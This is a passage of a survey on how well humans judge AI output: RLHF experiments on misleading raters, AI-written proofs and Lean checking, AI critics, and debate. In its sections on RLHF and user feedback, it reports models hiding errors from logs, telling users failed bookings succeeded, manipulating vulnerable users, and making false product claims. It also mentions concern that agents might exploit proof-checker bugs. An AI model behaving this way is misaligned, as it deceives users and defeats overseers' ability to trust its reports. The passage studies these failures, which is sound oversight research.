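Wen and colleagues presented these results as a product of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment but found problems when they ran its code.

The biggest problem was in the reading task. During reinforcement learning, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, or about 360 words, although the average story was about ten times that long. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that they lacked the information needed to settle 86–88% of the questions. Some stories were too long for Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens, but the code cut them far more than necessary.

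The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, either A or B depending on the run. Before reinforcement learning, the model already answered B in 88.5% of cases. A model that gives the same letter regardless of the question has not learned to read the story, though it can still learn to argue for that letter.

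They then fixed the setup by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with a newer Llama model, and requiring the model to reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. It had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story was essential for learning to answer correctly. But they no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as the reward rising while accuracy fell. This suggests that the original result also depended on the older model or its prompts.

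But by that definition, a model is not reward hacking if its accuracy stays flat while its arguments become more convincing. Raters could still accept more of its wrong answers, and Chandna and colleagues did not run the human study needed to find out whether they do. Their repair also gave the reward model help that the original raters lacked, because the new prompt marked which quotations matched the story. This may explain some of the improvement.

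The programming task had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result, but they did not rerun the experiment to check. They also did not rerun the reading task with the task-specific reward, although that reward model had also been trained without seeing the stories.

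### The authors' reply and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted on LessWrong in December 2025. They describe the work as a "model organism", a deliberately simple case built to study a fault. They argue that the flaws in the reward were intentional and stood in for raters who don't have time to check a long document. They add that they never instructed the models to deceive people, showed them examples of deception, or explicitly rewarded it. They also point out that popular training software often shortens long inputs, and that developers without much computing power may have to accept this. They acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about the line between intended and unintended deception.

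This reply is more persuasive about the reward model than about the shortened stories. Raters with three minutes miss much of a long passage, so a reward that partly ignores the facts is realistic. But real raters can skim for relevant lines, which the reward model couldn't do. Cutting the story for the model being trained just prevents that model from finding the answer, which doesn't imitate a hurried rater. The original paper also didn't mention these features, and it contrasted its own "standard, innocuous practices" with other researchers' artificial setups.

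The critique doesn't invalidate the measurements of human error, because real people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models despite the flaws in how those models were produced. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can make a model's mistakes harder to detect without making the model more accurate. Given the critique, the programming result is stronger evidence about training than the reading result, but it comes from ten raters and from a reward that imitated raters instead of being trained on their judgments.

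The claim that ordinary RLHF makes errors harder for raters to see is much weaker than it first seemed. In the reading task, the model usually couldn't find the correct answer, and the reward couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The model could therefore learn almost nothing except how to sound right, much as in the selection example when every available answer is wrong. Developers may face similar conditions on problems that are too hard for both their models and their raters, but many training questions are easier.

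The repaired experiment doesn't show that the remaining mistakes were easy to catch, either. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the repaired experiment, while the false positive rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original. Raters would then approve about 20 wrong answers per 100 outputs, compared with 24 before training. The model would be more useful overall, but raters would be much more likely to approve any given wrong answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how far standard training on annotators' ratings leads models to do so.

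### When raters see only part of what a model did

A rater given three minutes could have found the right passage with more time, but sometimes the rater can't see the evidence because an AI system did much of its work out of view. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does in this situation.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose the rater would value a visible failure at −4, a skipped installation at 0, and a hidden failure at −10, because the user wouldn't know anything was wrong. If the log contains no message about the installation, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. A rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20% values such a log at 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0, or −2.

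The rater therefore prefers the empty log to the visible failure, so training rewards hiding errors, even though the rater considers a hidden failure the worst outcome. The rater would prefer the visible failure only if they thought a hidden failure was more than 40% likely.

More generally, training on such ratings maximizes how good the model's behavior looks, given what raters see and believe. Averaged over everything the model does:

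apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

If the behavior that earns the best ratings is not truly the best, raters are scoring a worse behavior higher. They must therefore overestimate it more than they do the best behavior, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first possibility "deceptive inflation". They call the second "overjustification", because the model gives up some real value to prove that it did well. For example, if raters assume that a silent installation never happened, the model may learn to print a long, unwanted log.

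The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, given their beliefs. It shows which kinds of failure must occur when the two best behaviors differ, but not how often they differ or by how much. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the model behaved and reasoned perfectly. In practice, a rater's beliefs may come from earlier models that did not hide their errors.

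A developer could try to correct for what raters believe. In four small simulations where standard RLHF failed, this correction led to the best behavior in three. But the developer has to know the raters' beliefs, and sometimes even that isn't enough. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the developer can't learn from ratings of successful installations how much raters object to that setting.

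### Feedback from users

The same problem can arise when a chatbot's users do the rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

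The researchers then had another AI model screen out harmful conversations before each round of training. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but training still rewarded bad behavior, and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The screening model had more trouble recognizing this as a problem.

In another scenario, users asked for advice about harmful habits, and only 2% of them would reward the model for encouraging those habits. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. This kind of harm can also be hard to see in average ratings. If 2% of users accept harmful advice 90% of the time instead of 40%, the acceptance rate across all users rises by one percentage point.

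Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so their results show what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how often people give it. They also expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn tactics that work on annotators in general but can't adapt them to one person. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT‑4o update suggests that feedback from real users can also make a model's behavior more harmful.

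In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two small Llama models on ratings of a chatbot's advice, given by an AI model playing a shopper. One was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the AI shopper saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. The researchers then asked 200 people to shop for products with certain features, such as a television with 8K resolution. The participants couldn't see the features and had to rely on answers from one of the two models. They rated the model's service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and those who had bought a product could then return it.

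| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (buying nothing = 0, unsuitable product = −1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

People who used the model trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well their decisions turned out.

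The human test didn't include the model from before this training, so it can't show how much the training changed people's judgments. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) supplies part of that comparison by measuring what a Llama model claimed before and after training for immediate satisfaction. The share of answers claiming that a product had the requested feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked it, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the model had no information about the feature. The model's internal probabilities changed much less than its claims, which suggests that it had not simply become confused about the products.

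This is fairly strong evidence that training for immediate approval can produce false claims that real people act on. It is weaker evidence about training on human ratings, because an AI model supplied the ratings and the human test covered only ten shopping scenarios. The participants couldn't check the chatbot's claims, so their mistakes don't show poor judgment. But a developer who looked only at the participants' first ratings would have seen the model that misled people more score 0.05 points higher than the other.

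## Can people judge text whose form is foreign to them?

The shoppers who relied on a chatbot's claims about televisions could understand those claims but couldn't check them. Other AI text is hard to judge because readers can't follow it, or can follow each line without seeing how the argument works. Mathematical proofs are a good test of how well people judge such text, because a proof is right or wrong however it reads, and computers can check a growing number of them.

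### How AI proofs differ from human ones

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three AI models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek work that builds geometry and number theory from a short list of definitions and assumptions. For each proposition, the models received only the statement and the definitions, assumptions and earlier propositions they could cite. The researchers then compared the models' citations with those in Heath's standard English translation.

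Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two proofs' citations as the number of items both cite divided by the number at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C, D and E, they share two of five items, for a similarity of 0.4. Claude Opus 4.6 proved every proposition three times. The average similarity was about 0.68 between its own runs and 0.37 between its proofs and Heath's. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Heath's. The models tended to build the argument from the foundations where Euclid would cite an established result.

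These figures don't show how far AI proofs differ from human proofs in general. Three runs of one model should resemble each other, and Heath's text is a single human source. Proofs written separately by two mathematicians might also have a similarity well below 0.68. But different models' citations overlapped more with each other than with Heath's, so the style isn't unique to Claude Opus.

Much of the difference also comes from how much detail the proofs spell out. The *Elements* has 132 definitions, many of which its proofs never explicitly cite, whereas the researchers told the models to list everything they used. The table shows how often each model took the same route as Heath. An AI judge sorted the proofs, and two human experts checked part of its sorting of Opus's proofs.

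| Author of the proofs | Average length (words) | Same citations as Heath | Same route, different detail | Different route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heath's Euclid | 314 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 568 | 5% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | 6% | 87% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | 2% | 63% | 35% |

Fable wrote the longest proofs but stayed closest to Heath's route, so a proof's length is a poor guide to how unfamiliar its argument is. Opus departed from Heath's route more often on harder propositions, in 10% of cases where Heath's proof was shortest and 69% where it was longest. If the same holds in research mathematics, AI proofs will be least familiar where readers most need help. But Li and colleagues compared citations, and a proof with unusual citations may still be easy to follow.

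*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares 96 projects from OpenAI's collection of AI-written Lean proofs with mathlib, Lean's main library. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. An author can shorten a proof by proving a repeated piece once and reusing it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening possible through reuse, and mathlib's achieved 73%. If complete reuse would shorten a proof from 1,000 steps to 600, the proof would have 876 steps at OpenAI's rate and 708 at mathlib's.

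The AI proofs also contained many intermediate claims that served no purpose. Removing the intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs smaller, compared with 13% of mathlib's. Readers tend to use such claims to tell where an argument is going, so useless ones could mislead them.

Part of the gap in reuse comes from Lean's automated commands, which search for proof steps. Among proofs that call none of them, the figures were 55% for OpenAI and 86% for mathlib. OpenAI's proofs are also longer, mostly because they use more automation. Mathlib is a shared library that its contributors maintain for reuse, so the comparison is between new proofs and relatively polished ones.

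AI proofs in ordinary language can look polished and still be hard to judge. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao finds their spelling, grammar and formatting nearly flawless, but complains that they dwell on trivial points and hurry past, or even obscure, the new ideas. He also thinks a proof can be too slick. In a human proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often marks a step that the author found difficult, so the reader knows where to slow down. If every step reads equally smoothly, a referee has to find the difficult ones without such clues.

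### How expert graders fare

For *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians wrote research-level problems and graded AI models' proofs. Each problem's author scored the answers from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a full solution) without knowing which model had written them. In a small reliability check, other judges graded some of the same answers. The scores matched in 56.2% of cases and were within one point in 89.6%. In about one case in ten, they differed by at least two points, which is the difference between minor progress and a full solution.

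If graders used the four scores equally often, chance alone would produce 25% agreement, and their 56.2% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.42. That is close to the 0.43 for people who compared AI research reports, although proofs have a much clearer standard of correctness. This is probably partly because the scoring scale measures progress, so two mathematicians can agree on where a proof fails and still disagree about how much the rest is worth. The graders also marked whether an answer showed useful or insightful reasoning, and Schmitt and colleagues attribute disagreement on such marks to differences in what mathematicians value. The 56.2% figure therefore doesn't mean that experts disagree about correctness nearly half the time.

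This work was harder because the models almost never reported being stuck. Instead, they produced convincing but wrong proofs, often relying on published results that don't exist. Graders found fundamental misunderstandings in 10% of the solutions, including some that a professional in the field would be unlikely to have. A referee can usually assume that an author who handles advanced material also understands the basics. That assumption is risky with an AI proof, so the referee may need to check parts they would normally skip.

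A convincing proof can also mislead the company whose model wrote it. First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians pose research problems they have solved but not published. In February 2026, OpenAI released attempts at all ten problems in the first round. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that at least five had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had thought its answer to problem 2 was likely correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and outside mathematicians' analysis.

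For some problems, possibly including problem 2, OpenAI's staff had picked the best of several attempts. Choosing proofs by inspection favors convincing ones, whether or not they are correct, much as training on ratings does.

The second round, in June 2026, had stricter grading. The First Proof team ran four AI systems itself and had 30 mathematicians vet the answers, according to Castelvecchi's *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026). Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes the graders as paid specialists who met for two days at Harvard to do work that normally takes at least half a year. One organizer, Lauren Williams, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task".

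The graders passed a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to patch, as many journals do. Some answers were so borderline that the best system's score was either six or seven out of ten. Knowledge of the literature also mattered, because several answers to one problem copied phrases from an earlier paper without citing it, which only a reader who knew that paper would notice. The results can't show how often the graders were wrong, because their verdicts were used as the correct labels in this round.

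Critics of a proof make mistakes too. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced on August 1. One assessment appeared to find an error in a formula from a result about quantum information. OpenAI had written the probability of failure as a symbol with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula referred to the probability of success instead. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, which might have had a counterexample. The auditors withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

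None of the 18 assessments now contains a confirmed error in a main result, but the amount of checking varies. Two reviewers of another result found no mistake, yet one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because parts of the argument were too compressed to verify. Averaging their recommendations would hide that some steps remain unchecked. The Sienickis also took part in the project they are reviewing, so they aren't outside reviewers.

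Later work can sometimes support a result without anyone rereading the original proof. Another researcher has since proved a stronger version of one of OpenAI's ten results, on the difficulty of finding the nearest point in a lattice. If the definitions match, the stronger theorem implies OpenAI's, even if OpenAI's proof is flawed.

### What a proof checker settles

A Lean proof consists of a formal statement of the theorem and a series of steps meant to prove it. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic, and the proof's tone, author and layout don't affect the result.

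In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, describes submitting a proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined to look for an error, saying that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one that is hard to find, and suggested translating the proof into the proof assistant Lean. Fukui did so with the help of AI and found that the manuscript had never proved one necessary claim. The reviewer had been right to be suspicious but couldn't have said which step was missing.

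The reviewer's caution makes sense when few claimed proofs are correct. Suppose 1% are correct, and a referee accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, the referee would accept 9 correct ones and 99 wrong ones, so only about 8% of the accepted proofs would be correct. A checker that never accepts a wrong proof would reject all 99. It would also reject a sound argument with a missing step until someone filled the gap, so it may accept fewer correct proofs than the referee.

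The checker itself could have a bug. AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and people soon discovered several in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, according to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026). Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unprompted, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

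On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, open since 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean code, but no paper. He explained that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

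Reading the code for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

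| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | It was already part of mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem with mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

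Nobody had to understand the proof to answer these questions. Only the first required judging what a text meant, and that text was a short definition rather than millions of lines of argument.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

The four questions come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London. Buzzard uses a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean to show how easily a statement can go wrong. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His version looks right, but in Lean the natural numbers include zero. Setting a, b and c to zero satisfies the equation, so the statement is false.

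Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but its kernel would reject any attempted proof. A misstated theorem that is true and easier to prove than the intended one would be more dangerous, because it could pass every automatic test.

A Lean proof can also prove a different theorem from the one in the paper's headline. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the check covers the main result.

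Checking a formal statement can take a lot of reading. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis needed little, because mathlib already contained a trusted version. But the company Axiom announced that its AI system had proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the formal statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it.

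When a proof exists in both Lean and ordinary language, readers also have to ask whether the two versions make the same argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, warns that a mistranslated Lean proof could lead mathematicians to accept a wrong written one. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the paper found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The written proof may still be correct, but the Lean check is no evidence of that because the kernel checked a different argument from the one people were reading.

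### Does it matter if nobody can read a proof?

A group of mathematicians objected to the Riemann proof the day it appeared, in the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They argued that AI companies were putting technical validity above "accountability, clarity, accessibility, and understanding", and that no person could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. They said the hypothesis matters because it has guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and that an unreadable proof doesn't advance understanding in the same way.

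The statement also says that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. The following day's checks largely settle this point but don't address the others. Tao had warned in August that someone might soon prove a major result in a way no human could explain. He thinks a proof contributes fully to mathematics only after other mathematicians have understood it and worked it into the theory of their field. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen likewise argue that people want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely for techniques they could use elsewhere, so an incomprehensible one would be worth less.

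Others put more weight on reliability. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, but the referees could say only that they were 99% certain of his proof. He later led a project that checked it by computer. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), he writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof of it would remove that assumption from all of them, even if no one could explain the proof.

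Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, sees the complaint about unreadable proofs as moving the goalposts after AI has met an earlier standard. He also suggests that an opaque proof may have an equivalent version that people would understand more easily. One sign of such a version would be its size when it is written using a shared library of familiar concepts and without repetition.

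Five days after the Riemann proof was released, a rewritten version proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 150 times fewer than the original. Fukui also describes a 265-page guide for human readers, but it leaves 13 of the assumptions behind its central inequality unproved. On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offered a short derivation that still lacks one necessary bound. Much of the original length was therefore avoidable, but a complete account that people can follow is taking longer.

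Readability doesn't guarantee that a proof is right, either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, a specialist had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours of posting it, Vakil noted that readers using AI models had found problems and reported them to him.

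Alpöge's proof is correct but very hard to learn from. Masullo's draft is in a form that mathematicians can read, but it apparently has problems. A developer who wants proofs that are both correct and useful can use the checker to verify correctness and ask mathematicians about clarity and significance.

### Fields without a proof checker

In most fields, nobody can state a claim precisely enough for a computer to verify an argument for it. Software comes closest, because developers can run tests and sometimes prove that a program meets a formal specification. But a test covers only the cases someone thought to include, and in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, some wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote. No program like Lean's kernel can check a medical answer or a policy report. If experts can't follow such a text, they have no good reason to approve it, even if the model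 has done well on problems with checkable answers.

The experience with human graders generalizes better. The mathematicians were judging work in their own fields, against an unusually clear standard of correctness, and sometimes had several days. They still disagreed about partial successes and borderline flaws, and an early favorable judgment of one proof turned out to be wrong. Experts without these advantages are unlikely to find unfamiliar AI text easier to judge. Recording which steps a reviewer has checked, as the audit did, would be just as useful for a long legal or medical analysis, where "no error found" can also mean that nobody checked.

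Human mathematicians often help their readers by describing the insights and false starts that led to a proof, but Tao finds current AI tools opaque about how they solve problems, especially proprietary models whose workings are company secrets. Even when readers can see the reasoning a model wrote before its answer, those without a checker have to follow it and decide whether it supports the answer, as they would with an unfamiliar proof.

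## Do better procedures and AI help make raters more accurate?

Few fields have anything like a proof checker, so developers who want more accurate ratings usually have to improve the rating process. They can change the rating format, give raters more time or better sources, combine several verdicts, or supply an AI model that looks for errors. A drawback of AI help is that raters also have to judge whether the model's output is reliable.

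### Comparing outputs or scoring them

A rater can compare two outputs or score each one against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both formats with 51 practicing lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. The researchers varied quality by telling the model to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in precision, depth of analysis and four other respects. The lawyers alternated between formats from task to task.

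| Result | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| How often the answer meant to be better came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order (1 is perfect) | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation for comparisons is so high because it pools about 50 judgments per task, which cancels much of the noise. A third of the individual comparisons still went against the intended order.

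The better answers also tended to be longer. To test the effect of length, the researchers regenerated weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. About 66% of the original preference for the better answers, measured as the amount above 50%, was associated with length. If that share held for all the comparisons, removing it would lower the comparisons' success rate from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. This adjustment may be too large, since a thorough legal answer often has to be longer.

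The intended order is also an imperfect gold label. When GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighboring quality levels, it preferred the one meant to be better in only 67–69 of 100 pairs, so some "excellent" answers may have been no better than "good" ones. Rubrics can also show why an answer scored badly, which a preference can't, so developers still need them to check details such as whether a summary left out a filing deadline.

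### Time, sources and instructions

Reviewers may miss serious defects when they have too little time. Staff at Los Angeles's main trial court have about four minutes to check whether a company collecting a debt has met over a dozen legal requirements before it wins by default against someone who hasn't responded. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 92 requests and found serious defects in six, none of which the court had rejected. Law students with up to ten minutes per case rejected the request in 8 of 11 reviews of seriously defective cases. But the students also had a checklist and 80 minutes of training, so it isn't clear how much the extra time helped.

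Extra time is less useful if raters spend it confirming an answer they have already seen. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 106 freelancers spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. The questions covered surgery, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right. After their research, they were more confident in that answer even when it was wrong.

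Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4. This group was right 73% of the time, and the other half 74%. Anyone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. Ten people who did their research without any AI help also averaged 73%, but two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than anyone in the main groups. The AI's answer may have held back some good researchers, though ten people are too few to be sure.

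Clearer instructions and practice can make raters more consistent. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), four researchers judged critiques of experiment designs, and their agreement (kappa) on one type of critique rose from 0.48 in the third round to 0.77 in the fourth. The rise could mean they understood the task better or had settled on a shared convention.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) provides better evidence that practice improves accuracy. Online workers checked sentences from Gemini's answers. Their unaided accuracy, measured against gold labels, rose from 75.1% in the first wave of experiments to 82.7% in the third, although weaker raters may also have dropped out.

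### AI models that point out errors

An AI critic reads an output and lists possible errors for the rater to check. OpenAI tested one, CriticGPT, in 2024 (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). CriticGPT filled in a contractor's review form with possible bugs, and the contractor could keep, edit, delete or add comments. Contractors often kept or deleted comments but added them less often. They wrote more complete reviews with CriticGPT than alone. They also reported more false or trivial problems than unaided contractors, but fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

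OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Part of the gap arises because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. The second contractors' judgments also weren't checked against a gold label, so a false criticism that convinced them would have counted as a success.

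Newer AI critics still miss errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. He didn't count false alarms, but *To Err Is Human* (2025) checked for them with a different AI checker. Human reviewers confirmed 83% of the 316 mistakes the checker reported in published papers. The checker also found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

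Litvak and *To Err Is Human* measured only the critics, while *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) also tested people using AI feedback. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. But the researcher who set the correct scores had also seen the AI's comments, so revisions toward the AI's scores may look like a bigger improvement than they were.

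Dong and colleagues replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that were off by at least two points. The experts' stated agreement distinguished these from correct scores with an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. So the experts were not simply copying the AI, though smaller errors would be harder to spot.

A critique can also make raters agree more without making them more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a test in which four people scored a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The test is weak evidence because it covered only one paper.

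### Showing evidence or giving a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's assessment help raters. They built a fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about it and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority 71.3%. Using the human verdict for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain from dividing the work in this way is:

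gain = share given to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on that share)

Here that is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. The method works only if people do better on the cases where the AI has low confidence.

The researchers then gave different groups of raters nine kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved overall accuracy. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's verdict, which these raters did not see, was right. On sentences where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the verdict was right (86%), but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

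When the human raters saw evidence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because these raters worked later and could have taken part before. By the third wave, the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, reduced accuracy.

AI recommendations did help in Worledge and colleagues' randomized trial with 66 law students. Half reviewed cases alone, while the other half saw an AI recommendation on each legal requirement, with quotations linked to the relevant page of the case file. Students with AI help were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. For the date of the last payment, which determines whether a claim is too old, accuracy was 88% with AI help and 78% without it.

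Most of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid cases. They rejected seriously defective cases about as often with help (9 of 11 reviews) as without it (8 of 11). The clearest exception was when companies asked for more money than their original complaint allowed, which students caught 17 times out of 18 with help and 11 times without.

These students probably benefited from the AI's verdicts because the AI was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, and the students could quickly check its citations. They corrected most of its wrong recommendations but followed some. The task was unusually well suited to AI help because the questions were narrow and the answers were somewhere in a file of about 55 pages. The students were reviewing ordinary court filings, so the trial doesn't show how well such help works on text from models trained to win approval.

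### Debate, step by step

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with statements about little-known technologies:

1. A participant chose between a true and a false statement and reported their confidence.
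2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, as the researchers had assigned. They wrote up to 100 words at the same time, read each other's arguments, and repeated this for three rounds.
3. The participant read the debate and chose again.

Other participants had a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned statement that could be true or false. The study collected 507 human judgments in total. The table also includes group votes, which the researchers calculated afterward from individual answers.

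| Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

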